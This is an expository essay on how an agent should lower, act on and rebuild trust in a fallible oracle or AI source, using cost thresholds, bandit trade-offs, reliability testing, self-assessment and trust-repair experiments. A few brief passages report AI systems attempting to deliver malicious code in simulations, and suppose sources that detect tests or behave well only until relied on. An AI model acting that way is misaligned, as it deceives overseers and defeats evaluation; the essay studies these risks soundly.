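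The 60 per cent figure covers only cases in which both models were wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model's error predicts another's. Some of the agreement may also come from misleading questions that would fool almost anyone. Still, Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a measure that allows for differences in accuracy. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that the errors one model repeats often differ from another's, so an agent can still benefit from asking a second company's model, though less than if the errors were independent.

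A shared maker matters most when the failure comes from something the maker does to all its products. If a company trains every model to finish tasks by almost any means, dishonesty by one is a reason to examine the rest. But models from the same company can also differ greatly. In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often tried to deliver malicious code and its Opus 5.5 never did, though Opus 5.5 more often suspected it was being tested. Someone who knew only about Mythos 5 would have had good reason to be wary of Opus 5.5. After seeing Opus 5.5's own results, they would have had good reason to be less wary, though not completely reassured.

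## When should lower trust lead to less use?

Whether to rely on a source depends not only on how much an agent trusts it, but also on how much harm an error would do, how hard the answers are to check and how good the alternatives are. The same fall in trust can therefore justify carrying on as before, checking more answers or replacing the source. Giving up a source also has a drawback, because an agent who no longer consults it often stops learning whether it is any good.

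### Using, checking or replacing

Suppose a harbour office loses £1,000 whenever it acts on a wrong answer. It can pay £5 to have someone check an answer first, and the check always reveals the truth. It could also stop using the oracle and ask a person who charges nothing but is wrong on 5 per cent of questions.

If the oracle's chance of error is p, acting on its answer unchecked costs p × £1,000 on average. Checking costs £5 whatever p is. The office should therefore check an answer when

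chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Here that means whenever the chance of error is above 0.5 per cent. Asking the person costs 0.05 × £1,000, or £50 a question. The office should replace the oracle only if asking the person is cheaper than both using the oracle unchecked and checking it.

The table applies the rule to three estimates from earlier calculations. The first two are from before and after the oracle's one error, for an agent who started with even odds that the oracle was perfect. The third is for an agent who thinks the error may be a sign of a breakdown.

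| Estimated chance of error | Use the oracle unchecked | Check the answer | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% | £0.02 | £5 | £50 |
| 1% | £10 | £5 | £50 |
| 26% | £260 | £5 | £50 |

The office should keep using the oracle rather than the person at 0.0025 per cent, where checking is wasteful, and at 1 per cent, where checking is worthwhile. At 26 per cent, the person is much better than the unchecked oracle, but checking the oracle is better still, so the office should switch to the person only if checks take too long or cost more than £50. Many people in the 2015 experiments lowered their trust in a good model and switched to their own worse forecasts without making this comparison.

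The right response to an error may also be to do nothing. If most of the boats are already ashore and a wrong answer would cost only £100, the threshold for checking rises to 5 per cent, so an oracle with a 1 per cent chance of error can still be used unchecked.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents that act on stored information. If an agent recorded a delivery address sixty days ago and is 72 per cent confident in it, it can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. Any score based on the address alone would be the same in both cases.

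### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check is worth paying for only if some result would change what the agent does. Suppose the perfect check is unavailable, and the office can either act on the oracle's answer, which has a 26 per cent chance of being wrong, or hand the question to the person for £50. Before choosing, it can buy a £5 check that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the check confirms the oracle's answer, the chance that the answer is wrong falls to 3.8 per cent. Acting on it then costs about £38 on average, which is less than the person costs, so the check can save money.

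If the check is right only 80 per cent of the time, its agreement lowers the oracle's chance of error only to 8.1 per cent, which has an expected cost of £81. The office would ask the person whether or not the check agreed, so it shouldn't buy the check, even though it would learn something about the oracle from the result.

In Wang and colleagues' model, the alternative to acting is to do nothing, which carries a fixed loss. As the possible loss from acting grows, the best choice can change from acting at once to checking first, and then to declining without a check, because even a favourable result from an imperfect check is no longer enough to justify acting. They built a system that chooses checks this way and tested it on 640 simulated tasks. It spent 34 per cent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, completed slightly more tasks and caused about the same amount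 of harm.

Good updating doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven language models 324 scenarios in which a partner's work might be faulty. The models knew the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each stage. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 97 per cent of scenarios, but the others often bought checks that weren't worth the price. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was not to test a partner before deciding whether to replace it, yet Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought in these scenarios, 61 would have been useless even if they were free.

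Sonnet and Gemini also had to choose a contract for a partner who had just succeeded or failed. Both were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they chose too much in both cases.

Factories face a similar choice when they inspect parts. According to Papadakis, who worked in industrial quality control, the statistician W. E. Deming derived a rule that manufacturers should inspect either every item or none. If all items have the same chance of being faulty, any reason to inspect one applies to the rest. The rule assumes that the manufacturer continuously monitors the process and has removed any batches made while it was out of control.

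An agent who cannot see inside an oracle has no such monitor and must rely on occasional checks. Suppose an oracle breaks down once in 100,000 questions on average and then errs half the time, and nobody notices its errors without a check. At £5 a check, checking one answer in 25 costs 20p a question. A breakdown will then go unnoticed for about 37 questions on average, at £500 each, which adds another 19p a question. No single check is worth £5 by the simple rule, but without checks a breakdown could go unnoticed forever.

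### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain described a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls the bias created by this kind of avoidance the "hot stove effect". An agent who overrates a source keeps using it and soon discovers the mistake, but an agent who underrates a source avoids it, so nothing corrects the mistake.

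In the two-state model, an oracle that errs after a long correct run has about a 51 per cent chance of having broken down. If an office permanently abandons every oracle at that point, about 49 of every 100 it abandons will be working normally. If the office had kept using a working oracle, five more correct answers would have raised its trust in that oracle to 96 per cent.

The bias can arise even when people keep using a source but use it less. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who tries an option twice. Its payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average more than zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. When the learner averages all the payoffs, the first two make up two-thirds of them after a bad start, but only a sixth after a good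 one. As a result, the expected final average is −0.14, and 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative average.

Bayesian learners do better, but they are still partly subject to the effect. Denrell proves that their estimates are right on average across all the options they might face. But if payoffs and prior beliefs both follow bell curves, and learners sample more when their first impressions are good, most still end up with an estimate below the average of their prior, while a minority with high estimates balances them out.

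Statisticians call the underlying choice the bandit problem, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and learns only about the one they play. Playing the machine that looks best earns more now (exploitation), while trying another may reveal a better one (exploration).

Suppose the office can't check answers and learns whether a source was right only by acting on its answer. After the oracle's error, the office could switch to the person immediately or keep using the oracle until it errs again. If the oracle is broken, keeping it costs £450 more per question than asking the person, for two questions on average, or £900. If it is working, keeping it saves £40 a question. Assuming no further breakdowns, keeping the oracle until it errs again is cheaper on average if the office has at least 27 more questions to ask. With only a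 few questions left, the office should ask the person.

Chu and Huang found that language models can neglect the future benefit of learning about a partner. Some models chose a safeguard that was cheaper in the short term but kept them from getting information that would have improved their later decisions.

### When feedback depends on the decision

In 2023 the business school ESMT Berlin reported in *Machines can make better decisions than humans* that people may fail to learn how good a machine is because they overrule it. The school presented this as a finding about human decision makers, but the primary study, *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023), is a mathematical model with no human participants.

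In the model, a doctor decides whether to perform biopsies, with advice from a machine that may be better or worse than the doctor. The doctor learns whether the machine was right about a patient only after a biopsy, and updates only on those cases.

Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, and the machine detects nine of them but wrongly flags 50 healthy patients. A doctor who performs a biopsy on everyone the machine flags will see nine successes and 50 mistakes. The 940 healthy patients the machine correctly cleared never have a biopsy, so the doctor doesn't count them in its favour.

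de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better than the doctor but the disease is rare enough, the doctor's trust never settles. While the doctor follows the machine closely, its visible false alarms push trust down. Once trust is low, the doctor goes by their own judgement and sometimes performs a biopsy on a patient the machine would have cleared. Some of these biopsies show that the machine was right, so trust recovers and the cycle starts again. If the machine is worse and the disease is common enough, the doctor may become convinced that it is better.

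A doctor might avoid these traps by also learning from how often the machine flags patients, or by following up some of the patients it clears. So the model shows that selective feedback can keep a doctor's trust at the wrong level, but it does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

Many studies of AI advice give participants no feedback to learn from. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 paper, cites a survey of 124 studies of decisions made with AI, only six of which told participants how their decisions turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received the correct answers learned within a few rounds to match their reliance to a model's accuracy. The paper also notes that people usually ask language models about things they don't already know, which makes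 errors hard to spot, so feedback may be scarce outside the laboratory too.

### Running a source in parallel

An office that has lost trust in its oracle can act on the person's answers while still recording the oracle's. It sees each evening whether the river flooded, so it can update the oracle's track record without risking £1,000 on a wrong answer from it. This removes the main difficulty of the bandit problem, because the office learns about both sources whichever one it follows.

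Parallel running can work even when feedback is incomplete. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who notes the machine's advice but always acts on their own judgement will eventually learn whether the machine is better. The doctor still learns the truth only about patients who have a biopsy, but these now include some whom the machine would have cleared.

This method requires the office to pay for two sources, and the person's answers must be good enough to act on in the meantime. If a strategic source can detect that nobody is acting on its answers, it could also behave well only until the office starts relying on it again.

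People may also make poor use of complete feedback. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 people received advice from an algorithm while playing 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against human opponents. After every round, players could see what they would have earned with the opposite decision. When they had just rejected advice that contradicted their first choice, they rejected advice again 79 per cent of the time if they had won or drawn, and 58 per cent if they had lost. After a win, they seemed to ignore what the opposite decision would have earned.

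Consistently following the algorithm raised the chance of winning a round from 31 to 35 per cent and cut the chance of losing from 35 to 31. Yet players rejected half the advice that contradicted them and did no better than their unaided opponents. They may still have been reasonable, because the algorithm's edge was worth only about 4.6 points over 50 rounds, and luck alone typically moves a score by nearly six. Players did learn something from the algorithm's record, since those who saw it give winning advice in the early rounds rejected less of it later.

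### False alarms

Ignoring an alarm that works well can be rational if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose an alarm sounds before 99 per cent of floods and on 1 per cent of days without a flood. If the river floods on one day in ten, the chance of a flood after an alarm is 92 per cent. If it floods on one day in 1,000, the chance is only 9 per cent, because false alarms on the many days without a flood outnumber the real ones.

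Suppose also that moving the boats costs £100 and prevents a loss of £1,000. At a 9 per cent chance of a flood, ignoring the alarm costs £90 on average, slightly less than moving the boats. But if the office can check the river first for £5, it needs to move the boats only 9 per cent of the time, and the average cost falls to £14. Ignoring the alarm is therefore rational only if the office has no cheap way to check it.

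Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that responding to a cry costs the villagers $60 (an hour's work for six people at $10 each) and that ignoring a real wolf costs them $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The villagers should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even if nearly nine in ten cries are false.

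In the fable, the villagers give up after two or three false cries. By the rule of succession, three false cries and no true ones leave a 20 per cent chance that the next is true, so they gave up too soon. The chance falls below 10 per cent only after nine false cries. Fewer would be enough if the villagers had good reason to think the boy was lying for fun.

The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after false alarms, can make it sensible for forecasters to issue fewer warnings. Roulston and Smith consider the case where following a warning costs little, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the probability threshold for issuing warnings. The best threshold is then 58 per cent, even though a fully rational public would want warnings at much lower probabilities. This is close to the 60 per cent that Britain's severe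 weather service used for its early warnings. But when dangerous weather is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5 per cent.

The model relies on an assumption about how strongly people react to false alarms, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood. Field evidence is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation order made people less willing to leave the next time. The tornado study measured casualties, so it can't show directly that people ignored warnings, and the hurricane study relied on people's own accounts of their decisions. A long run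 of false alarms may also have a different effect from one or two.

### Rare disasters and blame

A user who can't tell in advance which tasks a system will do badly has to judge it by its average accuracy, as in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). Critics object that this doesn't account for rare disasters or the need for someone to take responsibility.

The objection about disasters is right that a more accurate source can be the worse choice. Suppose the oracle errs on 1 per cent of questions and most errors cost £1,000, but one error in a hundred costs £1 million. The average loss is then about £110 a question. A person who errs five times as often, but whose errors always cost £1,000, loses an average of only £50 a question. The rule for using, checking or replacing also favours the person, because it multiplies the chance of each error by its cost.

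Estimating the chance of a disaster is harder. The oracle in this example causes a disaster once in every 10,000 questions, so it has a 98 per cent chance of answering 200 questions without one. Its record is therefore almost no help in estimating that risk, and the office has to rely on what it knows about how such systems fail. The office might also be unable to survive a loss of £1 million, in which case a low average loss isn't enough to justify using the oracle. The system that Wang and colleagues built has a separate limit on the probability of serious harm, and it won't act above that limit even if the average loss is acceptable.

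Blame for relying on AI changes an employee's best choice more than the employer's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who is penalised for relying on AI. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, a worker who is 85 per cent sure of their own answer will keep it. The worker avoids the penalty, but the employer gets an answer that is less likely to be right.

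Such penalties can arise even if nobody intends them. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models skilled workers who predict better than an algorithm and unskilled workers who predict worse. If only skilled workers overruled the algorithm, doing so would prove that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start overruling it too. Weitzner cites a study of bail decisions in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. That fits the model, though he accepts that some judges may simply have made mistakes.

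Accountability can also have value. A person who must answer for a flood may take more care, and the boats' owners may want someone to explain what went wrong. The office can estimate what this is worth and include it in the comparison. If the oracle errs on 1 per cent of questions and each error costs £1,000, choosing the person costs £40 a question more than using the oracle unchecked, and £45 more than checking its answers. A named employee who carries out those checks and takes responsibility for the result may provide most of the accountability at a much lower cost.

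## What would justify restoring trust?

A harbour office that starts checking its oracle's answers after an error needs to know when to stop. If the oracle's reliability is fixed, the oracle must give another 201 correct answers after its one error to regain the office's earlier trust. In the two-state model, ten correct answers are almost enough, because a badly broken oracle would almost certainly have got one of them wrong. But ten answers barely help distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of half a per cent, so the evidence an agent needs depends on what it wants to rule out.

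### The rule of three

Suppose the operator has repaired the oracle, and the agent treats it as a new system. The agent wants evidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent. An oracle with error rate p answers n independent questions correctly with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The agent can ask for a run so long that an oracle with an error rate of 1 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing it:

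0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The oracle therefore has to get 299 questions right in a row. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the general formula is n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting an error rate below 1 per cent takes about 300 consecutive correct answers, and supporting one below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. At one flood forecast a day, 3,000 answers take more than eight years.

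The 95 per cent confidence means that an oracle with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would fail the test at least 95 per cent of the time. The probability that an oracle which passes is good also depends on the prior. If 99 of every 100 repaired oracles err on 1 per cent of questions and the other never errs, about five of the 99 will pass along with the perfect one, so most of the oracles that pass will still have the 1 per cent error rate.

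### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a flood oracle. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that critical aircraft systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They show that if an observer starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a system run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to watch the system run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

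Finding and removing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one military command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. The rest are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

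When testing is too short to establish the required reliability, strong prior beliefs can still justify trust, but the confidence then comes mostly from those beliefs. An observer who can test a system for only a thousand hours, and wants an even chance that it will run for a million without failure, must believe it is almost that reliable before testing begins. A simple design or a good record from similar products can justify some of this prior confidence. A mathematical proof can too, although it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

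Many readers took the argument to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that the limit varies with the system and the evidence available. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment matter more. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance that the program checking the results is broken and passes everything, a million passes will not reduce that chance.

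### Testing again after a repair

The best-studied case of a failure followed by a repair comes from nuclear safety. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) consider software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. To be 99 per cent confident that the software fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, a regulator who starts with a uniform prior must see it handle 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If it fails during the test, engineers must remove the fault, and the regulator must decide how long the next test should be.

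Repeating the original test is less strict than it looks. It gives no credit for the successes before the failure, but it also ignores the failure, so an unrepaired system would eventually pass if it could keep retaking the test. Littlewood and Wright instead count every result and assume that the repair made no difference to reliability. The table shows how many further successes the system then needs.

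| When the failure happened | To be 99% sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 | To have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Both requirements are met by 4,602 successes without a failure. If the system does fail, the second requirement always makes the new test longer than the original, while the first makes it shorter if the failure came late. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second because it concerns what the system will do. Being 99 per cent sure that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 does not limit how high the rate could be in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

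Littlewood and Wright assume that the repair achieved nothing, which may seem too pessimistic. They defend the assumption on the grounds that faults vary enormously in how often they cause failures, so the one the engineers removed may have been trivial. In another respect the assumption is too optimistic, because a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility.

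Their uniform prior is also an assumption, and a cautious assessor may not want to rely on it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as the probability that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and then uses the prior that gives the worst result among those that fit these beliefs. In one of their examples, a system that has failed once needs 52,320 trials in total to support the claim about the next 46 emergencies, compared with 9,229 under the uniform prior.

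With some starting beliefs, no number of successes can restore trust after a failure. Suppose the assessor says only how likely the software is to be perfect, and has no opinion about how good it might be if it is imperfect. A single failure rules out perfection. The assessor must then plan for the worst remaining possibility, that the software almost always fails, even after a million successes. This amounts to total distrust. The agent who gave even odds to a perfect oracle avoided it by spreading the other half of the prior evenly. Here, the assessor needs positive evidence that the software is good even if it has faults.

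### When the old record counts again

Rebuilding trust from nothing is wasteful when the agent knows what went wrong. Suppose the operator traces the oracle's error to a faulty rule that applies only on nights of heavy rain and an easterly wind. Such nights make up 2 per cent of the total, and the rule gives the wrong answer on half of them, so it causes errors on 1 per cent of all nights. Ordinary forecasts would take about 300 nights to show that the repair had worked. But the agent can also test the oracle on data from past storms of this kind. If the fault is still there, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 1 in 32, so passing five of these tests is slightly better evidence than 300 correct ordinary forecasts. The tests should use storms that the engineers did not use when making the repair, since the new rule may fit only the cases they used.

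The agent also has to consider whether the repair broke something else. Suppose it puts the chance of this at 10 per cent, and the alternative is an oracle that errs on 1 per cent of questions. Four correct answers will then lower the chance of a serious new fault, which makes half the answers wrong, to below 1 per cent. For a mild fault that makes 5 per cent of answers wrong, it takes 59 correct answers. Both figures are well below 299 because the agent knows from the old record how good the oracle was on ordinary nights. It can reasonably use that record if the engineers changed one rule, but not if they replaced the whole forecasting model, since the record would then describe a different system.

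New tests must also resemble actual use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless vehicle that built its record in autumn and winter and will now operate in spring and summer. An assessor with good reason to think that the new conditions are no more dangerous can combine the old evidence with the new, and so needs less new evidence. This "no-worse-than" assumption is harder to justify for a repaired system, because a bad repair would make it false. The assessor has to support it by inspecting the repair, since the old record contains no information about the repair.

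The tests should also be independent of one another. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even very slight correlations between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. If the system can recognise tests and behaves better during them, a clean test record may be weak evidence that it is reliable.

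An agent can start using the source before it has all this evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Peter Bishop and colleagues in which a vehicle enters service in stages, so that early use carries little risk and safe operation justifies wider use later. A simple version for the oracle uses the uniform prior. If the office wants a 95 per cent chance of no errors in the next batch of unchecked answers, it can accept a batch of 10 after 190 correct answers, and a batch of 100 after 1,900. The office still has to find out afterwards whether the answers in each batch were right.

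### The source's own assurance

The oracle's own word that it is working again is weak evidence, though asking would be much quicker. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, explains why with an imaginary island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor meets someone who is equally likely to be either. If this person says that another islander, also equally likely to be either, is a knight, the visitor should give that a probability of 3/4. If the person claims to be a knight, the probability is only 2/3, because every knight and half the fools would make that claim.

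The difference arises because a fool who is wrong about himself is always too generous, while a fool who is wrong about someone else may be too generous or too harsh. If the island also has knaves, who always answer wrongly, and all three types are equally common, claiming to be a knight doesn't raise the speaker's expected reliability, because knaves make the claim as often as knights do.

If a system displays "working normally" whatever its condition, the message is no evidence that it has recovered from a failure. An operator's claim to have fixed a fault has the same weakness when it gives no details, since a careless operator would say it too. A statement that gives causes and dates, as Anthropic's did for its 2025 serving faults, is more useful because customers can check those details.

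### Bootstrapping

An agent can also rely on a source's reports without noticing. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, which Barnett discusses, Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. On the first day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After ten days of this, she decides that a gauge with a perfect record must be reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion whatever the gauge had read. A harbour office would make the same mistake if it recorded every forecast as correct without looking at the quay.

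It is harder to say which step was the mistake. Some philosophers think that Roxanne may trust each reading by default, but may not use the readings to establish that the gauge is reliable. Barnett argues that this position is unstable. If the gauge has five possible readings and shows one at random each time, the chance of ten correct readings in a row is about 1 in 10 million. Someone entitled to believe that all ten were right can hardly remain unsure whether the gauge works.

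Barnett therefore puts the mistake on the first day, when Roxanne believed the gauge without any reason to think it reliable. An agent's confidence in an answer should instead match how reliable it expects the source to be. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing and right half the time, an agent with no view of its own should give the source's first answer a probability of 3/4. Half of the probability belongs to a perfect source that was right, a quarter to a guesser that was right and a quarter to a guesser that was wrong. The chance that the source is perfect is still one half, so collecting more answers without checking them does not raise it.

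On this view, using a source to assess itself is not a special kind of mistake. The source's statements about itself deserve some weight if the agent already has grounds for trusting it. Without such grounds, they deserve none of the weight that Roxanne gave her gauge. Asking a source directly also differs from bootstrapping because the answer can be unfavourable. On the island of knights and fools, for example, anyone who denies being a knight must be a fool.

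A self-test can still be good evidence. Suppose engineers have deliberately broken many copies of an oracle and found that its self-test catches 90 per cent of the faults, with false alarms in 1 per cent of working copies. A pass then lowers the chance that an oracle is broken from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. This evidence is good because the engineers knew which copies were broken without relying on the copies' own reports.

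### Experiments on regaining trust

People may start trusting a system again for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) tested whether people trust an algorithm more if they think it learns from its mistakes. In one study, 400 people read about an algorithm or a psychologist that assessed personality. Some read only that 80 per cent of its assessments had been correct. Others read that the figure was 60 per cent for the first three months, 70 per cent for the first six months and 80 per cent for the first year. Reading about this improvement raised average trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale, but made no difference to trust in the psychologist.

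In another study, 300 people chose whether an algorithm or a psychologist would assess someone's personality. They learned nothing about the psychologist, and they believed that an accurate choice could win them a $1 bonus.

| What people read about the algorithm | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| 80% correct | 50.5% |
| 80% correct, after improving during the year | 66.3% |

People reasonably trusted the improving algorithm more. If it made the same number of assessments in each half of the year, a score of 70 per cent for the first half and 80 per cent for the whole year means it was right 90 per cent of the time in the second half. People who saw only the yearly figure could not have known this.

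A further study with 200 people raised trust without any such evidence. Participants estimated the quality of a work of art using either their own judgement or an algorithm's. When the researchers called it an "algorithm", 43.6 per cent chose it, compared with 66.7 per cent when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". Neither group learned how accurate it was. The label suggests only that the system can improve, not that it has. A system that keeps learning also keeps changing, which is a reason to give its older results less weight. Participants in these studies only read about errors, so the effects might be smaller after a failure that had harmed them.

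Apologies can restore trust too, but their effect depends on the kind of failure. In experiments that Peter Kim and colleagues published in 2004, people watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either because she didn't know the tax rules (a failure of competence) or because she broke them deliberately to please a client (a failure of integrity). An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, while a denial worked better when it concerned integrity.

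The first result makes some sense, because someone who admits not knowing a rule can learn it. The second result is a poor guide to whom to trust. If honest accountants always deny such an accusation and dishonest ones deny it nine times in ten, a denial lowers the probability of dishonesty only from 50 to 47 per cent. An operator accused of rigging an oracle would likewise have reason to deny it whether or not it was true.

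In 2006, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues studied how trust recovers in a game where people repeatedly decided whether to hand money to a partner, who could share the proceeds or keep everything. When the partner had only been selfish, a consistent run of fair behaviour restored trust, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. Trust never fully recovered within the experiment if the partner had also deceived them, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of fair behaviour.

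That caution can be rational, since the partner may be waiting for a better chance to deceive, like the enemy in Sobel's model. An agent that has caught an oracle's operator lying therefore learns little from another 300 correct answers to unimportant questions. It would learn more if the operator gave true answers that cost them money, or if a new operator took over who had nothing to gain from a false forecast.
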